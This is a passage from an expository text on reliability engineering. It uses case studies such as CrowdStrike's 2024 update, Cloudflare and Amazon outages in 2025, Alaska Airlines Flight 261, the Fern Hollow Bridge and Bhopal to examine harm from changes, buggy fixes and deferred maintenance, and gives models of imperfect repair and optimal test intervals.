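A change can introduce the mistake that causes an outage or expose one that has been there for years. Google records the triggers and root causes of its outages separately. New versions and configurations triggered most of them, but the most common root causes were faulty software (41%) and failures in the development process (20%). Poor rollout planning accounted for only 7%.

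Govindan and colleagues describe a case in which several safeguards interacted badly. A Google network site had three copies of its control software, so that another could take over if one failed. Workers shut down a router that connected the copies so they could change its power cables. A backup connection took longer to take over than the copies were set to wait before assuming that their partners had failed, so two copies took charge at the same time. A watchdog program ended the conflict as intended, but a bug left the remaining copy with wrong information about the network. The site lost all its traffic, which moved to other connections and overloaded them.

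The cable work caused this failure under the counterfactual test, since the site would otherwise have kept running that day. But the mismatched timers and the bug were latent faults that a broken router could have exposed later, so cancelling the work would probably only have postponed the outage. When a change would introduce a new bug, cancelling it prevents the outage altogether. Statistics that record only the trigger don't separate these two cases.

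Exposing an old bug through a planned change can even be useful, much like periodically testing a diesel generator. Engineers who make the change during working hours can watch for trouble and undo the change if needed. They may not be able to do either if the same bug first appears in an emergency.

### When the fix is wrong

Bug fixes can themselves cause failures. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes that developers had made to four large operating systems after release. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were wrong and affected users. For bugs that depend on the timing of tasks running at once, the figure was 39%. Some wrong fixes only fail to remove the original bug and don't make things worse.

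Developers who had never worked on the files in question made 27% of the wrong fixes. Unfamiliarity may be part of the problem, but judging that requires comparing this figure with the share of correct fixes made by such developers.

At these rates, debugging may stop improving a program. Linger writes in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* that products often reached a point where programmers introduced new errors as fast as they fixed old ones. He was promoting a rival method at IBM, so he had a reason to stress the failings of the usual one.

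Another IBM researcher, Edward Adams, asked in 1984 whether customers should install fixes for bugs that had not yet troubled them. According to Hatton, about 2% of the faults in Adams's data caused most of the failures, while a third almost never caused any. Most of the benefit came from fixing the few troublesome bugs, which users tended to find early. Adams concluded that for most bugs found after the code had been in use for hundreds of months, a typical customer would do better to wait until a bug caused trouble before installing the fix.

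Fixing a rare bug can cause more failures than it prevents. Suppose a bug would cause a customer one failure in 1,000 years, and the fix has a 1% chance of introducing a bug that causes one failure a year. On average, the fix removes 0.001 failures a year and adds 0.01, ten times as many. If the original bug caused one failure a year, the same fix would remove a hundred times as many failures as it adds.

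This reasoning applies to bugs that users run into by chance. Attackers look for security holes and can exploit a rare one as often as they like, so a hole that has never caused trouble may still need an early patch.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack. It runs in the innermost part of Windows, where it can monitor more activity and is harder for attackers to disable. However, a crash there brings down the whole computer.

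The company sent out two kinds of update. Customers could hold back new versions of the program until others had tried them. Small data files with new attack patterns went to every computer at once, because a delay would help attackers. CrowdStrike's analysis of the failure, published in August 2024, traces it through both kinds:

1. In February 2024, a new version of Falcon added a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
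2. CrowdStrike tested the new type in March and sent out patterns that used it in March and April. These patterns accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never looked for the missing value.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a particular value in that field. Its checking tool passed the file, because the tool also assumed that the program supplied 21 values.
4. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

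CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had reached about 8.5 million computers by then, including many at airlines and hospitals. Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't downloaded it, but most of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often after typing a long key to unlock an encrypted disk. For a computer without outside help, this was an unrecoverable error, one that leaves a system unable to detect or undo its own fault.

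The July file triggered a bug that was already five months old. Customers who had delayed new versions of Falcon still received the file immediately, because the delay did not apply to such files. Testing the file on a few Windows computers would have revealed the problem within minutes. CrowdStrike has since begun sending such files out in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them.

### Cloudflare's change of December 2025

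Cloudflare passes web traffic between visitors and its customers' websites and filters out attacks. In early December 2025, the developers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a security flaw that let attackers run their own code on some servers. To protect customers whose sites were vulnerable, Cloudflare wanted its filter to read up to one megabyte of each request instead of 128 kilobytes.

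While gradually introducing the larger limit, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off through a settings system that applies changes across Cloudflare's whole network within seconds.

Turning off the tool meant skipping one of the filter's rules. In an older version of Cloudflare's software, a later step still tried to read that rule's result, which didn't exist, and stopped with an error. The bug had been there for years, but nobody had switched off a rule of that type before. For about 25 minutes on 5 December, websites accounting for roughly 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare carries returned error messages instead of pages.

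Only customers who were on the older software and used Cloudflare's standard set of protective rules lost service. The newer version, written in a programming language that prevents this kind of mistake, kept working.

The engineers had taken much less care over the change that looked trivial than over the one that looked risky. Cloudflare already knew that its settings system could spread a mistake everywhere at once. On 18 November, an oversized data file for its bot filter had crashed servers across the network, and the company was still working on safer distribution when the second outage happened. The system's speed also helped the engineers recover. They sent out the old setting as quickly as the new one, and because the servers could still receive it, nobody had to visit them in person.

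### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon's outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 started in software that routinely maintains the addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other services rely on. No engineer had made a new change. One program regularly plans which servers should receive traffic, and three copies of a second program apply the plans independently for reliability.

One of the copies became unusually slow while applying an old plan. Meanwhile, another applied a much newer plan and began deleting outdated ones. The slow copy had checked earlier that its plan was newer than the one in use, but that was no longer true when it overwrote the new plan with the old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the database in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. The automation couldn't restore the addresses, because the missing plan left the records in a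 state that blocked further updates.

Engineers restored the addresses by hand after about two and a half hours, but other Amazon services had trouble for much of the day. One problem came from another safeguard, automatic checks that remove servers when they don't respond properly. The checks began removing new servers that worked but hadn't yet received their network settings. Engineers had to switch off the automatic removal to get the capacity back.

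The three copies protected Amazon against the loss of any one, but also allowed two to interfere with each other. Automation avoids errors caused by fatigue or skipped steps, but it can repeat a job so often that very unlikely combinations eventually happen. A program that makes ten updates a minute makes more than five million a year, so a one-in-ten-million coincidence should happen about every two years. Gunawi and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which a faulty upgrade script reinstalled the software on computers holding live data.

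### The case for small, reversible changes

Many software engineers accept that changes cause most outages, but argue for making smaller changes more often. If a release contains one change, engineers know where to look when something breaks. Govindan and colleagues argue that continuous small changes, combined with other protections, made Google's networks more reliable.

Google recommends using automation to introduce changes gradually, detect problems quickly, and undo changes that cause problems. In a staged rollout, a few computers receive a change first, and the rest receive it only if those keep working. Rollback returns a system to its state before the change. Engineers can also install new code with its function switched off, then turn the function on later for a few users at a time. If the function causes problems, they can turn it off without reinstalling anything.

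A staged rollout works well for a fault that affects every computer quickly. For rarer faults, the size of the first stage matters. If a fault affects a fraction f of computers, the chance that at least one of n computers will show it is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault affects one computer in 1,000, releasing an update first to 100 computers has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while releasing it first to 5,000 has a more than 99% chance. CrowdStrike's file crashed nearly every Windows computer that loaded it, so a first release to ten computers would have been enough to reveal the fault.

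Small releases help programmers find a bug sooner and undo one edit instead of many, but they don't by themselves reduce the number of bugs. Suppose programmers make 100 edits, each with a 1% chance of containing a serious bug. A single release with all of them has a 63% chance of failing, and 100 separate releases have a 1% chance each, but the expected number of bugs is one in both cases. If each release adds its own risk, for example because every server has to restart, splitting up the edits can increase the total number of failures.

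The best evidence for the controls comes from Liu and colleagues. Google made network changes pass through a system that limits simultaneous changes, checks the network's health and can reverse some operations. It also requires operators to move traffic away from equipment before changing it. The annual rate of incidents fell by more than 73% after Google introduced the system, and their total duration, adjusted for network size, fell by 82% over five years.

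The staff who built the system assessed it themselves, without a comparison group. They argue that it deserves most of the credit because it was Google's main investment in reliability in those years, which is plausible but hard to check. The system also works partly by slowing changes down, so the result is stronger evidence for careful rollout and rollback than for frequent change.

### The DORA surveys

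DORA, a research programme now owned by Google, is the main source for the claim that frequent releases are safer. It surveys software professionals about how often their teams release changes, how many of these fail and how long recovery takes. Its 2024 report sorted the answers into four groups.

| Group | Releases | Changes that fail | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Several a day, as needed | 5% | Under an hour |
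| High | Daily to weekly | 20% | Under a day |
| Medium | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Under a day |
| Low | Monthly to twice a year | 40% | A week to a month |

The teams that release most often have the lowest failure rate, and those that release least often have the highest. Between these extremes, however, teams that release more often have a higher failure rate.

The survey can't show that frequent releases make software safer. Good automated tests could make a team both faster and more reliable, and a team with fragile software may release rarely because it has learned to expect trouble. Respondents also estimate their own figures. Splitting a big release into small ones lowers the percentage of releases that fail even if the number of bugs stays the same, as in the example of 100 edits.

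A team with a low failure rate per change can still have more failures if it makes more changes. A team that makes 100 releases a month with a 5% failure rate has five failures a month, while a team that makes one release a month with a 40% failure rate has one every two and a half months. If the first team recovers from each failure within an hour, it loses at most five hours a month. The second loses an average of 67 hours a month even if each recovery takes only a week. In this example, recovery time affects the total time lost far more than the failure rate does.

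The DORA surveys have also asked about AI coding tools. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in the stability of releases and a 1.5% fall in the speed and volume of delivery. It suggested that this may be partly because AI makes it easy to write more code at once, which leads to larger releases. In the 2025 survey, about 90% of respondents used AI at work, and AI adoption was associated with faster delivery but still with less stable releases. These are correlations too, and teams under pressure to deliver quickly may both adopt AI sooner and test less.

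### Changes that rollback can't fix

A staged rollout protects only against faults that appear during the early stages. The bug that caused Google Cloud's outage in June 2025 passed through every stage undetected. In late May, engineers added new code, region by region, to a program that checks whether customers' requests are within their limits. The faulty part ran only when it met a certain kind of rule, and no such rule existed yet. On 12 June, somebody added one with blank fields. The rule spread worldwide within seconds instead of region by region, and the program crashed in every region.

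The new code lacked a switch that would have let engineers turn it on one region at a time. It did have an emergency off switch, which ended the outage in most regions within about 40 minutes. The largest region took nearly three hours to recover because so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the system they depended on.

Liu and colleagues note that rollback can't undo some outages, such as those where a change wipes data or cuts engineers off from the system they need to repair. Changes to the format of stored data can also be hard to roll back, since the old program may not be able to read what the new one has written. Separate backups and a separate route into the system help, but only if the same change can't disable them too.

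Companies that run websites can often accept a few failures in exchange for new features. Roth (2015), in *(Un)Reliability Budgets*, describes how Google balances the two by setting an allowance for unreliability. A service with a target of 99.99% availability can be down for about 53 minutes a year, and its developers may have to stop releasing new features once they have used up the allowance. Google's *Introduction* makes an exception for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes, where even brief failures can be fatal.

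Standby safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. CrowdStrike's faulty update was obvious because it crashed computers. If it had instead stopped Falcon from recognising a certain attack, every computer in the first stage would have kept running normally, and the company would probably have sent the update to all the rest. To catch such a fault, engineers have to deliberately create a demand on the safeguard, for example by running a harmless imitation of the attack on the first few computers and checking that the updated program still stops it.

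## Decay from neglect and deferred maintenance

A safeguard that nobody touches is safe from bad repairs and faulty updates, but it still rusts, cracks and clogs. Deferred maintenance can look the same on a schedule as a justified decision to intervene less, but only the justified decision rests on good evidence that the equipment can wait. When the American nuclear regulator allowed 15 years between leak tests of a whole containment building, it knew that separate tests would find most leaks. A city that leaves a hole in a bridge until next year's budget has no such evidence. Deferring the repair can still be sensible if spending the money elsewhere removes more risk, but the bridge will continue to need repair.

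### How damage speeds up

Many kinds of damage grow faster the longer they are left. Stress concentrates at the tip of a crack, and a longer crack concentrates it more, so each load extends the crack more than the last. If a crack lengthens by 10% every 1,000 flights, it takes about 7,000 flights to grow from 1 mm to 2 mm. Once it is 10 mm long, the same number of flights adds another 10 mm.

Corrosion can become more dangerous even at a steady rate, because less and less metal carries the same load. If a half-inch steel plate loses a hundredth of an inch a year, the stress in it is 25% higher after ten years and five times its original level after forty. Corrosion may also speed up, for example when a blocked drain keeps steel wet and flakes of rust and dirt then hold more water against it.

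Deferring maintenance can also make it harder. As with old software, manufacturers stop making spare parts for old equipment, the people who knew it retire, and records go missing. A quick repair may then become a large modification, with more opportunities for error.

### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On an MD-83 airliner, a motor turns a long screw inside a nut to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that helps keep the nose level. On 31 January 2000, the nut's threads gave way on an Alaska Airlines flight from Mexico, and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific, killing all 88 people on board. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the FAA, attributes the failure to wear from insufficient greasing and to the longer intervals that Alaska had adopted, with the FAA's approval, for greasing the screw and measuring the wear.

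| Flight hours between jobs | Greasing | Wear check |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska, mid-1980s | 500 | 5,000 |
| Alaska, from 1996 | About 2,550 | About 9,550 |
| Manufacturer's advice in 1996 | 3,600 | 7,000–7,200 |
| FAA requirement after the crash | 650 | 2,000 |

Alaska's greasing interval was within the manufacturer's advice, but that advice had changed greatly since the 1960s, when the designers specified 300 to 350 hours. The people who set the 3,600-hour figure did not consider earlier recommendations or consult the design engineers. Alaska used the maintenance histories of five aircraft to justify a longer interval for a group of many jobs that included the wear check, which nobody analysed separately. The NTSB criticised Alaska and the FAA for apparently treating a lack of past trouble with the screw as a reason to check it less. Frequent greasing may have prevented such trouble.

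A long interval also makes a missed greasing more serious. If a mechanic misses one on a 500-hour schedule, the screw goes 1,000 hours without fresh grease. On Alaska's last schedule, it would go about 5,100 hours. According to FAA's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261, N963AS*, dried residue had plugged the passage that carried grease to the threads. More frequent greasing might therefore have achieved little, but it would have given mechanics more chances to notice the blockage.

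An earlier wear check would probably have prevented the crash. In September 1997, mechanics measured the play between screw and nut at 0.040 inches, exactly the limit, and also at 0.033 inches, and the aircraft went back into service. Play normally grows by about 0.001 inches per 1,000 flight hours. The threads start to give way at about 0.093 inches, so over the next 9,000 hours the nut must have worn at least about six times as fast as normal. If Alaska had followed the manufacturer's flight-hour limit between checks, mechanics would have measured the nut again at least 1,800 hours before the crash, when it was probably far too worn to pass.

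After the Flight 261 crash, Alaska Airlines and other operators checked their MD-80s and found two more severely worn nuts, both on Alaska's aircraft, according to Aviation Maintenance Magazine. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) quotes the investigators' finding that the FAA's surveillance of the airline had been deficient for at least several years.

Interventions also harmed this type of aircraft. The crew of Flight 261 went beyond their checklist in using the stabiliser's motor to try to free it from a jam. This freed the stabiliser and started the first dive. On a Hawaiian Airlines DC-9, which has the same mechanism, blasting grit got into the grease and wore out two nuts in succession, at about 15 and 8 times the normal rate. At the faster rate, a nut just inside the limit could reach 0.099 inches if mechanics missed a single 2,000-hour check, so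 the investigators thought even the new interval might be too long.

### The Fern Hollow Bridge

The Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh collapsed on 28 January 2022 with a bus and four cars on it. The collapse seriously injured two people but killed nobody. The bridge was made of weathering steel, which needs no paint because it forms a dense layer of rust that protects the metal underneath. The layer forms only if the steel regularly dries out. Blocked drains had let water run down the bridge's legs, where debris kept the steel wet. NTSB's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge, Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, January 28, 2022* (2024) found that a corroded plate in one leg failed first, and that the city could have prevented the collapse by repairing or reinforcing the legs.

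Inspectors had reported holes in the legs since at least 2005. The largest measured 2 by 4 inches that year, 11 by 11 inches in 2013, and 12 by 12 inches in 2015. From 2007, every inspection report but one recommended repairs. According to the NTSB, the city acted on the four items that inspectors marked as critical, which concerned weight-limit signs, a corroded light pole and a brace that might fall. But inspectors gave the leg repairs a lower priority, and the city never made them. It also postponed a rust-inhibiting coating in 2009 because of the weather, and investigators found no sign that anyone applied it later.

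Better inspections might have saved the bridge, but more frequent ones probably would not have, because inspectors already examined it every year from 2014. They measured the steel without first cleaning off the rust, and the inspection plans did not identify the legs as parts whose failure could bring down the bridge. If the plans had done so, inspectors would probably have marked the repairs for action within seven days. Engineers also overestimated the bridge's strength in a 2014 calculation. If they had calculated it correctly, the city would have had to close the bridge.

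Road maintenance may have made matters slightly worse. The asphalt was nearly twice as thick as the inspection reports stated, but the city's paving records were too poor to show when the extra asphalt was added. In a computer model, the bridge could carry that morning's traffic despite the added weight if its steel was intact. Corrosion reduced its strength much more than the asphalt did.

### Bhopal

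On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held 42 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that reacts with water and gives off heat. About 40 tonnes escaped over the neighbouring shantytowns. The official death toll is 3,787, but the French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014) cites other sources that put it between 5,000 and 25,000. It also lists the safeguards that were not working.

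| Safeguard | Purpose | State that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Slow any reaction in the tank | Off for at least six months |
| Nitrogen pressure | Keep contaminants out | Missing since 21 October |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction | Disconnected |
| Reserve tank | Take liquid from a tank in trouble | Partly filled |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas | Poorly supplied with neutralising liquid |
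| Flare | Burn gas that passed the scrubber | Dismantled for maintenance |

Only some of this was deferred maintenance. Managers had deliberately shut off the refrigeration, and staff then disconnected the alarm because the warmer tank constantly set it off. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) attributes the flare's outage to a corroded pipe, so neglect may have led to a repair that then disabled a safeguard. According to the French account, the flare was out of service for a few days, but *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, puts it at about three months.

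Several of these safeguards were out of action at the same time, for shared reasons. The plant was losing about $4 million a year, and a 1983 cost-cutting programme had brought layoffs, less maintenance and fewer inspections. Production of methyl isocyanate had also stopped in October. According to the company's own report, quoted in the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, the scrubber went onto standby after production stopped, with about 83 tonnes of the chemical still in storage. Stopping production may have made the plant seem safer than it was.

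Restoring every safeguard might not have prevented the release. Even in good condition, the scrubber was too small to neutralise so much gas. Refrigeration would probably have helped more, since the company accepted in its report that a colder tank would have given staff considerably more time to respond.

Nobody has established how water got into the tank at Bhopal. Kok, Choong and colleagues note in *Bhopal gas tragedy* (2019) that workers were washing pipes as routine maintenance on the evening of the accident. One theory is that they left out a plate meant to keep the water away from the tank. Union Carbide blamed sabotage or a wrongly connected hose. If the first theory is right, a maintenance error started the accident after neglect had removed much of the protection against it.

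### The Derna dams

In September 2023, Storm Daniel destroyed two dams above the Libyan city of Derna, and more than 11,000 people died. The dams were over 50 years old and poorly maintained, and satellite measurements reported by Down To Earth showed they had been sinking unevenly by about 1.8 mm a year.

Neglect was probably not the main reason Libya's Abu Mansour and Al-Bilad dams failed in 2023. Engineers describe a dam's stability by its safety factor, the ratio of its strength to the load on it, and expect failure below 1. According to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Abu Mansour & Al-Bilad Dams (Libya, 2023)*, one model gave the upper dam a safety factor of 1.11 as built in a storm like the one that hit it, and 1.07 with the cracks that poor maintenance had allowed. Both figures are slightly above 1. The flood then rose over the top, which can quickly wash away an earth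 dam. A guard told International Crisis Group (2023) that the water was two metres above the upper dam before it collapsed.

Nemnem, Tanim and colleagues, in *How extreme rainfall and failing dams unleashed the Derna flood disaster*, concluded that even sound dams would have given the city little protection, but that the dams' collapse made the flood worse by releasing the stored water in a surge. Another study, described in Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *How the failure of two dams amplified the Derna Flood tragedy* (2025), attributes a nearly twentyfold increase in destruction to the dam failures together with poor risk assessment and warnings, and also points to a design flaw. A failing dam can be much worse than no dam because it stores the water it protects people from, whereas a dead smoke alarm leaves a house about as exposed as having no alarm.

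### Why organisations put work off

Deferring maintenance saves money now, but the damage comes later and often falls on somebody else. Maintenance can also be deferred without a clear decision. Pittsburgh had no schedule for cleaning the Fern Hollow Bridge's drains and no staff of its own to do it. A city representative said that poor records and personnel problems made it hard to work out why the maintenance had not happened, according to Pittsburgh Union Progress' *NTSB cites Pittsburgh, state, federal failures in Fern Hollow collapse* (2024).

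Managers can easily see what upkeep costs, but not which failures it prevented. If workers clean a drain and the bridge stands for another 20 years, nobody can tell when it would otherwise have fallen. Politicians also get more attention for opening a bridge than for clearing its drains. WITF's *Fern Hollow Bridge collapse should never have happened, officials say* (2024) reports that the NTSB's chair, at the meeting on Fern Hollow, quoted Kurt Vonnegut's complaint that everybody wants to build and nobody wants to do maintenance.

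In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) describe a "capability trap", in which a temporary cut in maintenance can become permanent. An organisation under pressure to produce more spends less time on maintenance. Output rises at first because equipment takes a while to deteriorate. Then breakdowns increase and repairs take up more of the staff's time, leaving even less for maintenance.

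In a made-up example, a crew has 100 hours a week and spends 40 on upkeep and 60 on repairs. Each hour of upkeep it skips adds an hour and a half of repairs the following week. One week, a manager borrows ten of the upkeep hours for production. The next week's repairs take 75 hours, which leaves 25 for upkeep. The week after, repairs take 82.5 hours and leave 17.5. Within three more weeks, the crew has no time for upkeep at all, although the manager borrowed only ten hours, once. If the crew instead does ten extra hours of upkeep one week, it needs only 45 hours of repairs the next and has 55 left for upkeep.

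A crew falls into the trap only if each hour of skipped upkeep adds more than an hour of repairs. If it adds only half an hour, the crew gradually returns to its old routine. Where upkeep causes more breakdowns than it prevents, as Waddington thought the bomber inspections did, cutting it frees time and reduces breakdowns. An organisation therefore needs to know how much repair time its upkeep saves to tell whether it is in the trap.

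The 2007 collapse of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis may not be an example of the trap, although *The Capability Trap*, a conference paper on how common the problem is, cites it as one. Investigators concluded that the designers had made some connecting plates too weak and that added weight had overloaded them. Corrosion did not play a significant role, according to MPR News' *NTSB final report* (2008). Some of the added weight came from earlier modifications and from materials for repairs under way that day, so the collapse had at least as much to do with work done on the bridge as with neglect.

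### Measuring the backlog

In its 2025 report card, the American Society of Civil Engineers gave US infrastructure a C, its best overall grade so far, and estimated a $3.7 trillion funding shortfall over ten years. In 2023, the Association of State Dam Safety Officials estimated that recommended fixes to most US dams would cost $157.5 billion, a figure that Scientific American's *Dams Worldwide Are at Risk of Catastrophic Failure* repeats. Both organisations know the subject well, but civil engineers would get much of the work, and dam safety officials have an interest in larger budgets. The totals also depend on the standard each organisation thinks infrastructure should meet.

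The dollar value of a maintenance backlog is a poor measure of danger, because some of the most urgent jobs are cheap. Cleaning the drains on the Fern Hollow Bridge would have added very little to the national total. Condition ratings are a better measure, but they are also crude. About 7% of American bridges, or more than 40,000, are rated poor, as Fern Hollow was from 2011. Very few of them collapse in any year, and the rating doesn't mean that a bridge is unsafe.

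### Angkor's waterworks

Some historians and scientists have blamed failing infrastructure for the end of whole cities. Angkor, in modern Cambodia, is a well-studied example. It was founded in 802 and abandoned in the 15th century. Its people built a huge network of canals, moats and reservoirs to store water and control floods. National Geographic's *Angkor Wat's Collapse From Climate Change Has Lessons for Today* (2017) notes that they repeatedly extended and modified this network.

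*The demise of Angkor* (2018), by the geoscientist Dan Penny and colleagues, used archaeological data to model Angkor's water network on a computer. When the researchers simulated heavy floods, some channels eroded and took more water, which damaged the channels downstream, while others filled with sediment. Once the floods exceeded a certain size, the damage suddenly spread much more widely. In the University of Sydney's *Climate stress will make cities more vulnerable* (2018), the researchers describe the network as large, tightly connected and dependent on ageing parts.

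The model shows how the waterworks could have failed, but not that neglect caused the failure. Severe floods might have overwhelmed even a well-maintained network, and centuries of modifications may have made it more fragile. Experts also disagree about what ended the city. Discover's *How Climatic Changes Toppled The Ancient Megacity Of Angkor* lists a Siamese conquest, religious change and civil war among the rival explanations. In 2019, Penny and other colleagues reported sediment evidence that activity in the city centre had been declining since the early 14th century. If so, people may have stopped maintaining the canals partly because they were already leaving.

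Angkor is weak evidence that neglect alone can destroy a city, and better evidence that people can keep a complicated system going for centuries while repairing and changing it.

### Which kind of harm is better counted

Harmful interventions are easier to count than harmful neglect. An intervention usually has a date, a work order and a person who signed for it, so investigators can compare the equipment before and after. Some organisations also know how often the same job went well, as Eastern Air Lines did with its engine plugs. Few organisations record every job they put off and what happened next. Nobody appears to have counted both kinds of harm in the same set of equipment and compared them.

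Routine accident statistics probably understate the role of neglect. When a part wears out, investigators may record corrosion, fatigue or mechanical failure without asking whether timely maintenance would have prevented it. Harm from maintenance and testing also goes unrecorded, especially when a test causes a little extra wear, but a mechanic's mistake shortly before an accident is hard to miss.

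After a famous disaster, people probably blame neglect too much. Almost any old bridge or factory has overdue repairs, so people looking for neglect will usually find some, whether or not it contributed to the failure. To measure the risk, they would also have to look at similar structures with the same overdue repairs that are still standing.

More inspection was not always the remedy, even where neglect clearly mattered. Pittsburgh had known about the holes in its bridge for more than 15 years, and the managers at Bhopal knew that the refrigeration was off. Both places lacked a rule that forced someone either to fix a known fault by a certain date or to take the bridge or tank out of use.

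## How often to intervene: models of imperfect repair

How often to look for unknown faults is a separate question from how soon to fix known ones, and it depends on how each maintenance visit affects the equipment. The simplest models assume that every repair makes a machine as good as new. That is rarely true, so reliability researchers have developed models in which a repair can partly succeed or do harm.

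### Good as new and bad as old

A perfect repair restores an item to new condition ("good as new"). A minimal repair gets a failed item working again but leaves it in the condition it was in just before it failed ("bad as old"). Replacing a burst hose on a 20-year-old fire engine is close to a minimal repair, because the rest of the vehicle is still 20 years old. An imperfect repair falls between the two, and a harmful repair leaves the item worse than before.

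*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) reviews the main models. In Brown and Proschan's model, each repair is perfect with probability p, making the machine as good as new, and otherwise minimal, returning it to its condition just before it failed. If p is 50% and repairs come every ten years, then in the long run, just after a repair, half the machines are as good as new, a quarter are like ten-year-old machines, and one in 32 has gone at least 50 years without a perfect repair.

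Kijima's two models instead let every repair succeed partly. They use a machine's virtual age, which is the age of a never-repaired machine in the same condition. If Xₙ is the time between one repair and the next, Vₙ is the virtual age just after the nth repair, and q is the fraction of the ageing that a repair leaves behind, the models are

Model I: Vₙ = Vₙ₋₁ + qXₙ

Model II: Vₙ = q(Vₙ₋₁ + Xₙ)

In both, a q of 0 means perfect repair and a q of 1 means minimal repair. The table shows what happens when q is 0.5 and repairs come every ten years.

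| Repairs so far | Actual age | Virtual age, model I | Virtual age, model II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 8.75 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 10.0 |

In model I, a repair can undo only the ageing since the last repair. A water pipe would behave this way if each cleaning removed half of the scale formed since the last cleaning and the rest became permanent. In model II, a repair can reduce all the ageing so far, as if each cleaning removed half of all the scale in the pipe.

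This difference matters a great deal over a long life. Suppose the hazard rate rises by one percentage point for each year of virtual age. After a century, the hazard rate just after a repair is 50% a year in model I and 10% a year in model II. Model I repairs only delay the machine's replacement, while model II repairs can keep the risk steady for as long as they continue.

The effect of a repair also depends on whether it removes damage or age. *Stochastic comparisons of imperfect maintenance models for a gamma deteriorating system* (Mercier and Castro, 2024) analyses this distinction. If damage grows with the square of age, a ten-year-old machine has 100 units of damage. A repair that halves the damage leaves 50 units, while one that makes the machine five years younger leaves 25.

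"Good as new" isn't always the best condition either, because new equipment often has a high early failure rate. *Modeling Repairs of Systems with a Bathtub-Shaped Failure Rate Function* (2012) therefore defines a perfect repair as one that brings the item to the start of the flat part of the bathtub curve. Under this definition, repairing a very young machine can raise its virtual age and make it more reliable. Letting q exceed 1 adds harmful repair to Kijima's models, which *G1-Renewal Process as Repairable System Model* (2010) calls "worse-than-old". With a q of 1.2 and repairs every ten years, a 50-year-old machine has a virtual age of 60 in model I and 89 in model II, because in model II each repair also magnifies the harm from earlier ones.

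As Lindqvist points out, virtual age is useful only if the hazard rate changes with age. If the rate is constant, making a machine younger doesn't make it less likely to fail. Virtual age also describes wear better than it describes mistakes. The closed valves at Three Mile Island disabled the emergency feedwater system at once rather than aging it, and a model of how often to test such a system needs to include the possibility of a mistake that disables it.

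### The best interval between tests

Suppose a standby safeguard faces D demands a year and develops hidden faults at a rate of L a year, and somebody tests it every T years. As in Golay's calculation, hidden faults put the safeguard out of action for about LT/2 of the time. Each test also has a probability e of leaving the safeguard disabled until the next test, and a probability h of causing the accident outright, as the candle did at Browns Ferry. The number of accidents a year is then about

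D(LT/2 + e) + h/T

Lengthening the interval increases the risk from hidden faults at a constant rate of DL/2. It also reduces the risk from the tests themselves, at a rate of h/T², which shrinks as the interval grows. The total is lowest when these two rates are equal:

T = √(2h/(DL))

For example, suppose a safeguard is needed once a century (D = 0.01) and develops a hidden fault once a decade (L = 0.1). One test in 100,000 causes the accident (h = 0.00001), and three in 1,000 leave the safeguard disabled (e = 0.003). The best interval between tests is then about 52 days, and the accident rate is about 171 per million years.

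| Time between tests | From hidden faults | From faults left by the last test | Caused outright by tests | Total accidents per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 | 30 | 520 | 560 |
| 1 month | 42 | 30 | 120 | 192 |
| 52 days | 71 | 30 | 70 | 171 |
| 6 months | 250 | 30 | 20 | 300 |
| 1 year | 500 | 30 | 10 | 540 |

In this example, weekly tests are slightly worse than yearly ones. But testing twice or half as often as is best would raise the accident rate by only about a fifth. Because of the square root, an estimate of h that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of only two.

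The error probability e doesn't affect the best interval. Halving the interval doubles the number of mistakes, but each lasts half as long before the next test finds it.

No timetable can bring the risk to zero. At the best interval the accident rate is

De + √(2hDL)

which is a floor for that safeguard and that way of testing it. To get below the floor, the operator has to change the equipment or the work. Making tests four times less likely to cause an accident would lower the rate from 171 to about 101 per million years. Eliminating the disabling mistakes would save only 30.

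The formula leaves out the time a test takes. If each test puts the safeguard out of service for four hours, the best interval lengthens to about 62 days and the floor rises to about 200 accidents per million years. The formula also treats L as constant. If overhauls follow Kijima's model I and L rises with virtual age, the best interval keeps shrinking. By the time L has quadrupled, the best interval has halved and the part of the floor that depends on L has doubled.

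### Tests that miss their own mistakes

In the models so far, the next test always finds any fault that the last one left. But if a householder covers a smoke alarm's sensor to keep out dust and forgets to uncover it, the alarm may still beep as normal at every later test.

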